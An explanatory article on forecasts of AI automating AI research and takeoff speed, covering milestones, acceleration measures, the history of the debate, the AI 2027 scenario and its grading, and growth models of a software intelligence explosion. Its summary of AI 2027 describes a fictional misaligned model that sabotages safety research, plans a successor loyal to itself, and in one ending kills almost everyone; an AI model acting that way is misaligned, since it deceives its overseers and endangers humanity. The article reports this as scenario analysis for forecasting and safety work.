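# When will AI automate AI research, and how fast will progress go afterwards? Forecasts, indicators and disagreements

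## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and improving AI systems. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they increasingly run experiments and help decide which to run. Forecasters ask when AI systems will be able to do the whole job without people, and how fast AI will improve once they can.

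Forecasts of "when" are timelines, which predict the date at which AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasts of "how fast" are about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding people at most work. The shorter this period, the faster the takeoff. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, might drive a fast takeoff. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of progress into months or less.

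### How a model gets built

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day, by repeating a research cycle. It starts with ideas, such as a change to the model's internal design or a better selection of training data. Engineers code each idea and test it on a small model, since testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. The ideas that work go into a large training run, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data. This run can take three months or more. Post-training then makes the model useful through shorter rounds of training, for instance by letting it attempt coding problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The finished model can then help with the next round of ideas.

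These steps need different resources, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is over which resource runs out first. Thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results take labour, which AI can supply. Testing ideas takes experiment compute, the computing power that a company sets aside for research rather than for the final training of a model. A company has a limited number of chips, however many human or AI researchers want to use them. The large training run takes both compute and time, and hiring more researchers does not make a run already under way finish sooner.

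The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress by a small forecasting group, divides labour into coding and research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing and at learning from the results. Faster coding lets a team set up more experiments, while better taste helps it get more out of each one. The distinction matters most when chips are scarce, and the group expects further gains in coding to matter less and less as compute for experiments becomes the limit.

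Chan and colleagues also separate software advances, which improve data, algorithms, code and working methods, from hardware advances, which bring more or better chips. A company can use a software advance in its own research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to manufacture and build. So most of the argument about a sudden takeoff concerns the software-driven kind, which needs no extra hardware. That argument is mainly about the value of r, the returns to research effort. Progress in a fully automated research loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

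### An early date does not imply a fast takeoff

The date when AI automates AI research and the speed of progress afterwards are separate forecasts, though people often treat an early date and a fast takeoff as a single belief. Suppose AI automates AI research in 2028 at a company whose chips are already fully in use. The automated researchers produce far more ideas than they can test, so further progress has to wait for new data centres, and takeoff is slow despite the early date. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is actually more likely if the date is early than if it is late.

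Late automation followed by a fast takeoff is also coherent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has written that part of him expects an extremely fast takeoff if automation comes late, because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then and will be available to whatever method finally works. In simulations from his own group's model, however, early dates tend to go with fast takeoffs, since some of the assumptions that bring automation forward also make its effects larger. Kokotajlo is not sure the model is right about this.

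Careful forecasters therefore give separate odds for the speed of takeoff. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another member of the group, put a 30% chance on AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance on under three years. Both figures are compatible with coding being fully automated in 2027 or in 2040.

### The milestones, in order

"Matching human researchers" is too vague to date. The AI Futures Project instead uses a series of successive milestones, and defines each one by imagining the system being introduced into the present day.

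| Milestone | Rough meaning | Test in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Working without human coders, on 5% of the company's compute, the AI is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI | On 1% of the company's compute, the AI has research taste equal to a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best; it must also qualify as an AC |
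| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not necessarily all at once |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In those same jobs, the AI's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

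Despite the word "superhuman", a SAR only has to match the best people at AI research, and it might still be a poor lawyer. The milestone matters because a SAR is capable enough to run the research loop without humans. The later milestones are less firmly defined. The group measures leads in standard deviations, so if the best researcher at a company is three above the median researcher, an AI with twice that lead over the best researcher is nine above the median, a level nobody has observed. The group also says its step from research skill to general ability is very rough, which makes a date for TED-AI less certain than a date for SAR even when both come from the same model.

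The older and more popular term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. The AI Futures Project has mostly abandoned it, with good reason. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task was 2047. The median date for full automation of all human occupations, which sounds like nearly the same ability, was 2116. Companies also have their own terms. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as a system that would do all or virtually all AI R&D by itself, along with most scientific research that people can do remotely. Other people who predict "AGI by 2027" may mean something much less capable, such as a competent office assistant.

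Two people who agree on the ability may still be predicting the dates of different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six possible endpoints for a timeline, including when a system first exists, when it first affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. An "AGI by year X" forecast that specifies neither the ability nor the event cannot be compared with another forecast and probably cannot be scored afterwards.

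### Effective compute, uplift and acceleration

Forecasters also need a measure of AI progress. One is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains this year's model with four times last year's computation, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as effective, effective compute has grown twelvefold. This measure is attractive because it puts hardware and software progress on one scale.

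Any figure for effective compute depends on the test of ability and the model size chosen to measure it. The gain from new methods is estimated by comparing how much training the old and new methods need to reach the same ability, and the answer depends on how ability is tested. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raise this problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when they explain why their website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. The index, made by the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one score. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of size. A design change might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one that is a hundred thousand times larger, so there is no single figure for the gain from that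 change.

Two further terms, uplift and acceleration, are easy to confuse. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a researcher's labour. Acceleration is the factor by which overall AI progress exceeds its earlier rate. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of human work and five of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the researchers five times as productive, an uplift of 5, their work takes one week, the waiting still takes five, and the project takes six. If all AI progress consisted of projects like this, the acceleration would be ten divided by six, or about 1.7. Even infinitely fast researchers would only raise it to 2. Real teams would rearrange their work to wait less, so this calculation is too rigid, but it shows how a large uplift can produce only a modest acceleration.

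Estimates differ on how much a gain in researchers' productivity shrinks when it is converted into overall progress. Redwood Research guesses, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model), that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. The AI Futures Model implies about eight times. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the 4x uplift it observed, which would mean a factor of around 40, and Redwood Research finds that hard to believe. On any of these estimates, AI making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger deal than AI making staff 1.7 times as productive, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

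A forecast of acceleration also has to specify a baseline and a cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest rate the field sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research. Without the second condition, a company could meet the threshold by buying more chips.

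### From Good's machine to Christiano's doublings

The underlying idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better ones, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". His argument doesn't specify how fast this would happen, so it is compatible with an explosion that takes a weekend or a century.

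In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the rate at length online, and they later published the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky expected the jump to be local, with one project leaving the rest of the world behind, and to last weeks or hours. Hanson expected any such change to be gradual and spread across many actors. A blogger at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson but doubted that superintelligence was plausible at all. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky recast the question in terms of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Today's arguments over r address much the same question using data.

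Hanson had supposed that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. The AI researcher Paul Christiano then took up the gradualist case, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that will already transform the world. He defined slow takeoff in a way that people could check, as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

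Even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, enough to double world output in four years, whereas the world economy now grows about 3% a year. AI Impacts, a research project that looked for precedents, estimates that the equivalent of a fast takeoff (output doubling in some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long) has happened only in prehistory or close to it, between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

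Christiano's measure of takeoff speed also conflicts with the one in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three or four years is moderate by Bostrom's measure and may well be slow by Christiano's. A smooth takeoff can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's forecast, which the post describes, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, with no sudden jump.

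Economic output may be the wrong thing to watch. Yudkowsky objected that growth could stay ordinary until AI takes over. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) describe a less alarming way for capabilities to outpace output. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they expect growth of perhaps 4–5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years and consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely. That future could contain a fast takeoff in AI's capabilities but none yet as measured by Christiano's doublings. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by timing takeoff from one capability milestone to another.

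### Reading a median, a range and a condition

A forecast of this kind assigns probabilities to a range of dates. The headline year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 (the 10th percentile) and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085 (the 90th) or never. That range extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it. Forecasts are normally lopsided in this way because an event can come only so soon but can be late by any amount. An arrival in 2028 would fall within the range, so it would not have refuted the forecast.

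Forecasters also revise their medians. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and the group's dates have since moved earlier again. A shift of that size is small compared with the width of the ranges. Some published figures are also the raw output of a model, while others are what the forecaster believes after adjusting it. For example, the model gave late 2030 with Lifland's own settings, and Lifland added a year and a half, mainly to account for possible errors in the model and possible data shortages.

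Forecasts can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody deliberately slows development, but also sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date. The overall chance that SAR arrives by then is 60% of 75%, or 45%. The forecaster could truthfully publish either number, but only the first makes SAR look more likely than not by that date.

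## What do the published scenarios say will happen?

A forecast date doesn't explain the steps leading to it. Scenario writers try to fill in those steps by telling a story in which each development has to follow from the last. The best-known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It runs from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027.

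### AI 2027, step by step

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to be good at AI research, so that each can help build the next. The scenario gives each stage a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Multiplier |
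|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code very quickly if the task is well specified, but fails at even simple long tasks | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best human experts at building and running experiments; has the research taste of a company scientist at the 25th percentile | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | 4x |
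| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research; only the best human researchers still add anything | 10x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human | 50x |

The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments, so it is closer to an acceleration than to an uplift. But it covers only algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which continues at its normal rate, so the 10x multiplier in June 2027 makes AI progress overall about 5x as fast. A high multiplier also can't last. If human researchers would reach hard limits after five to ten years of work, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

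Throughout AI 2027, AI labour grows far faster than research progress. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. Progress is now limited by a shortage of chips for experiments and by Agent-3's poor choice of which experiments to run, rather than by coding. Even in June, research would slow by half if the humans left. Agent-4 can do the research without them, and 300,000 copies of it, thinking about 50 times as fast as people, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

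The jump to Agent-3 depends on two technical breakthroughs. The first lets a model pass on its thoughts as long lists of numbers instead of words. These lists could carry more than a thousand times as much information, but people can't read them. The second is a training loop in which the company uses a lot of computation to get unusually good answers from a model, trains a new model to produce answers of that quality with much less computation, and repeats the process with the new model. AI companies had used versions of this loop for years on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. In the story, it starts to work on research, where quality is a matter of judgement.

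In the scenario's political plot, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI research into one national effort in mid-2026, and its spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Later, Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. It quietly sabotages safety research and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks it in October 2027. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the Chinese project is only two months behind.

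At this point the story splits into two endings, which Lifland summarises in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode. In the "race" ending, the company carries on and has superintelligence by December. AI-run factories and robots multiply through 2028 and 2029 until the AIs no longer need people, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which happens to work, and people stay in control.

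### The date the authors expected

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Their forecasts were skewed toward later years, so the most likely year fell well before the median, and a scenario set in that year will probably turn out to be early.

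The mismatch is partly an accident of how long the scenario took to write. 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the project began in early 2024. The median had slipped by the time the scenario appeared, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a large amount of rewriting. Many readers then took the title as the group's forecast, and in November 2025 the authors added a correction at the top of the page. (The title of their 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is not a revised date either. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report Kokotajlo's description of it as a proposal and not a prediction.)

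The scenario could be years off on the date and still be right about the speed of takeoff. The authors' median guess was that AI would take roughly one year to go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### AI as a normal technology

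In the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that has become the standard statement of the opposite view. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in charge.

Their argument distinguishes three things that the term "AI progress" can cover. Methods are the models and training techniques that laboratories produce. Applications are the products that companies build from them. Adoption is the process by which people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Methods can improve very quickly while applications and adoption advance slowly. A model that does well on a benchmark may still be too unreliable to sell for a given job, and finding out takes trials in real conditions. Where mistakes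 can do serious harm, as in medicine, users and regulators want evidence of safety that only cautious use can supply. Organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first central power stations, because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

This argument is strong for the economy at large but much weaker for AI research. A company that builds a coding agent can give it to its own engineers the same day, without satisfying a regulator or persuading a customer, and those engineers are among the most willing adopters anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial reply is that more research need not mean faster progress. They pointed out that the number of machine-learning papers had been doubling in under two years, with no clear sign that important new ideas were arriving any faster, because researchers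 crowd into whatever is already popular. This is a reason to expect slower progress after automation, but not much reason to expect automation itself to come later.

Members of both teams narrowed the disagreement in a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until something like AGI exists, and that an AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about whether such a system is coming soon. This makes the two views hard to tell apart by looking at the world outside the laboratories. Even in *AI 2027*, bureaucracy hampers the US Defense Department's use of AI in late 2026, and most officials still underestimate the technology in May 2027, two months after AI has taken over coding.

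### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that people can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the early ones with events and expresses each result as a pace, where 50% means that one year of progress in the scenario takes two years in reality. The overall pace was about 65%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's original timeline forecast, made its own comparison in April. The table combines results from all three.

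| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's head start on its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between the best US and Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
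| China merges its companies' AI research | From mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| Defense Department contracts directly with a leading AI company | Late 2026 | July 2025 (Anthropic) |

The figure for overall pace depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. They prefer the lowest figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute and would otherwise dominate the result. The scenario also included a graph of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but they had made a mistake in the curve. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their actual model in which automated coding arrives in March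 2027.

The authors rate AI 2027's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate and its chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", as mostly wrong. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise in concern, although they suspect it was a bad measure. They were also too optimistic about security. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal hackers and disloyal insiders by mid-2026, but the authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI can do that yet.

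AI's effect on the speed of AI research is the quantity that matters most for takeoff. In February and August, it was well behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues used an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate covers only one company, Anthropic, and is imprecise. Its central figure was progress at about twice the historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end of that range, the acceleration would probably still be behind the scenario.

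FutureSearch had expected these developments much later than the scenario did, because experiments take time and models lack much of the organisational context that AI researchers need. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters says the story once seemed far-fetched but parts of it now feel uncomfortably familiar. In the scenario, Agent-1 becomes a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic described the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos Preview model in much the same terms in April 2026. It gave only about forty organisations access to the model, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027 in the scenario. FutureSearch noted that China had been nearly absent from events so far. It also moved its median forecast for a superhuman coder, which is what the scenario calls Agent-3, from 2032 to 2031.

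A one-year shift is modest, and some of the parallels justify no more than that. FutureSearch compares the story's purge of safety sympathisers from OpenBrain with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge blocked. In the story, officials remove individuals to protect secrets and the government stays close to the leading company, whereas the real government fell out with an entire company over the company's limits on military use. Both involve friction between AI safety and national security, but a reader looking for resemblances in a story this long will find some whatever happens. FutureSearch concedes that it can't count how many of the details came true.

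A more basic limit of the grades is that they don't yet test the scenario's central claim, that AI will greatly speed up its own development from 2027. AI 2027 based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores, and said that everything after that was far less certain. The grades so far are evidence that those trends continued at about three-quarters of the expected rate. They are very weak evidence on whether the multiplier on AI research speed can rise from 4 to 50 in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario is even harder to grade because it has few dates or numbers.

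### What a scenario can and cannot do

A detailed story is less probable than any one of its parts. Suppose a plot needs six events, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole plot then has a chance of about 12%, even though each event is likely. *AI 2027* contains dozens of such events. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals that the AIs develop a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under half, although the race ending finishes that way. Yet the added detail makes a story more convincing to readers, and Lifland counts it as an advantage of the format that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument.

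A scenario built from the most likely event at every step is too calm to be likely as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a very strange development that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely next month will never include it, yet it has about a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. The authors tried to allow for this, but Lifland now thinks they should have included more surprises, even though critics could easily have attacked each one.

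Some details matter more than others. If China never steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's research can still speed up just as fast, but the committee loses its main reason to keep going in October 2027. If models keep reasoning in words that people can read, AI 2027 says, misalignment becomes much easier to spot and the whole story more hopeful. Neither change much affects the date at which AI automates research. It therefore makes more sense to ask which conclusions depend on a wrong detail than to count the errors.

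Scenarios spell out steps that a date alone leaves out. Someone who writes "AI automates research in 2027" need not say how many copies run, on what share of the chips, or who is still in charge. *AI 2027* had to specify all of this. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of companies and governments, and on comments from more than a hundred readers. Its most useful finding may be that the team could not write a good ending with international politics they found realistic unless the safety problem was solved within two or three months of slowing down.

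A concrete scenario can also serve as a crude forecasting method. Kokotajlo writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, measures how fast events are moving along it, and stretches or shrinks the rest to fit. In August 2026, this method put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 if events were moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if they were moving at 60%. The method works only while events roughly follow the scenario, and it assumes that the pace measured before the takeoff will hold during it. A shorter scenario that Kokotajlo published in 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, anticipated models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million, and broad US controls on exports of AI chips. That record is impressive, but it comes from one forecaster, and his own team chose which successful predictions to highlight.

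Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, using language models to write most of the first draft. They advise governments to use AGI forecasts as military planners use contingencies, rather than as point estimates. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. They also point out that almost no AGI predictions have been settled, so forecasters have little against which to check their methods. The near-term numbers in *AI 2027* partly fill that gap, at least for the scenario's trend projections.

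Several institutions have published sets of scenarios, which are a better basis for preparation than a single vivid story. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures, each with two possible endings. The futures differ in whether automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and in whether one actor or many control development. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios, including a slowdown. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties into five futures meant to broaden officials' thinking.

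These sets cover a wider range of futures than *AI 2027* does, but they describe each path in less detail and are harder to prove wrong. GO-Science assumes no new policy, so that officials can try out their own ideas on each future. *AI 2027* includes one decision in its plot and describes what follows from each choice. That is closer to what Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to do, which is estimate how the outcome would change if a government chose differently. A forecast that some event has a 20% chance of happening is of little use to an official who can't tell whether any available action would change that chance.

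## When would automated research feed on itself?

In *AI 2027*, the multiplier on algorithmic progress climbs from 4 to 50 in six months because each AI system helps to build a better one. Such a feedback loop already exists, but it won't necessarily make progress keep speeding up. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After full automation, progress speeds up if and only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

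### Fizzles and explosions

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary computer that can run one AI researcher. The AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so after two months the computer can run two researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each halving doubles the number of researchers but takes three times as many papers as the last, so progress keeps slowing, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

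If the work instead grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the steps take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce grows. The dividing line is where each step takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which keeps every step at two months.

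### The law of motion

The standard model has the same structure but uses continuous quantities. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Applied to AI, it has A for the quality of AI software, E for the amount of research labour and c for a constant:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses 0.7 in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of software quality cuts the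 growth rate by about a third unless the workforce grows to compensate.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties E to A. If software that is twice as good lets a company run twice as many researchers on the same chips, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

So the growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. This definition doesn't depend on automation, so people can try to measure r now.

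Treating E as proportional to A is safest when software progress only makes AIs cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues point out that if it instead makes each AI more capable, one has to assume that a given gain in ability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. They call that assumption potentially questionable, and nobody has good data on it.

### How long a tenfold speed-up takes

Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when automation is complete. This corresponds to a continuous growth rate, g, of about 1.1 per year. In the equation, the growth rate t years later is g/(1 − (λ−β)gt). It reaches ten times g when the denominator falls to 0.1, after 0.9/((λ−β)g) years.

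With λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, r is 1.5 and the tenfold rise takes about 2.7 years. By then software is about 2,000 times as efficient as at the start and its efficiency doubles about every three weeks. The pace of progress takes a year and a half to double, but only just over a year more to reach ten times its starting level.

If λ is lowered to 0.42, r is 0.7 and the pace of progress halves in about five years. Progress fizzles, but software still becomes about 45 times as efficient over those five years, compared with 243 times if efficiency had kept tripling annually.

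How fast this happens depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but the tenfold rise would take about eight years. The speed also depends on the starting pace, which automation might change. Eth and Davidson guess that the arrival of a huge AI workforce could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. Starting from one doubling a month, the example with λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6 reaches its tenfold rise in just over four months. Even a fizzle would begin quickly from that pace. With r at 0.7 and no duplicated effort, Eth and Davidson calculate that successive doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a roughly thirtyfold improvement in the first year.

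Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months, after nine doublings. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and they assume the first takes 4.5 months. Their estimate is shorter than 2.7 years because the gap between their exponents is wider (0.39 instead of 0.3) and their starting pace is higher.

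Their λ of 1.40 is strangely high, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by a factor of 2.6, as if researchers never duplicated work and made one another more productive. Economists who use this model normally cap λ at 1. Setting λ to 0.7 while keeping Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.4 lengthens the tenfold rise to about two and a half years. Like the multipliers in *AI 2027*, the tenfold figure covers only software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also attributes half of recent progress to software, so overall progress would speed up only about fivefold.

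Chan and colleagues are cautious in another respect, because they start from today's pace and ignore the jump in labour when research is automated. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. An AI uses very roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of a human researcher's work, so that would equal a workforce of 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. AI companies employ thousands of researchers. With λ at 0.9, a thousandfold increase in E would make progress 500 times as fast overnight, according to the equation. This is a reason to distrust the equation for very large jumps. Jones built it for economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and it sets no limit on how much research can usefully happen at once.

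### Estimating r from history

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort every 12, r is roughly 12/9, or 1.3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, makes this comparison in three subfields, and Chan and colleagues take their exponents from it. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only range entirely above 1.

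These numbers are based on very little data. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement in each subfield, so they had to assume steady progress. They measured input by counting papers in a public database. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connection", which computer vision researchers popularised and language models depend on heavily. Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting outside research would raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own.

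They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and compute at about 1.3. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, total effort grew slightly faster than training efficiency, which they estimate grew at 1.1 a year, so r is just below 1. A reasonable change in how one measures effort is therefore enough to move r across the threshold.

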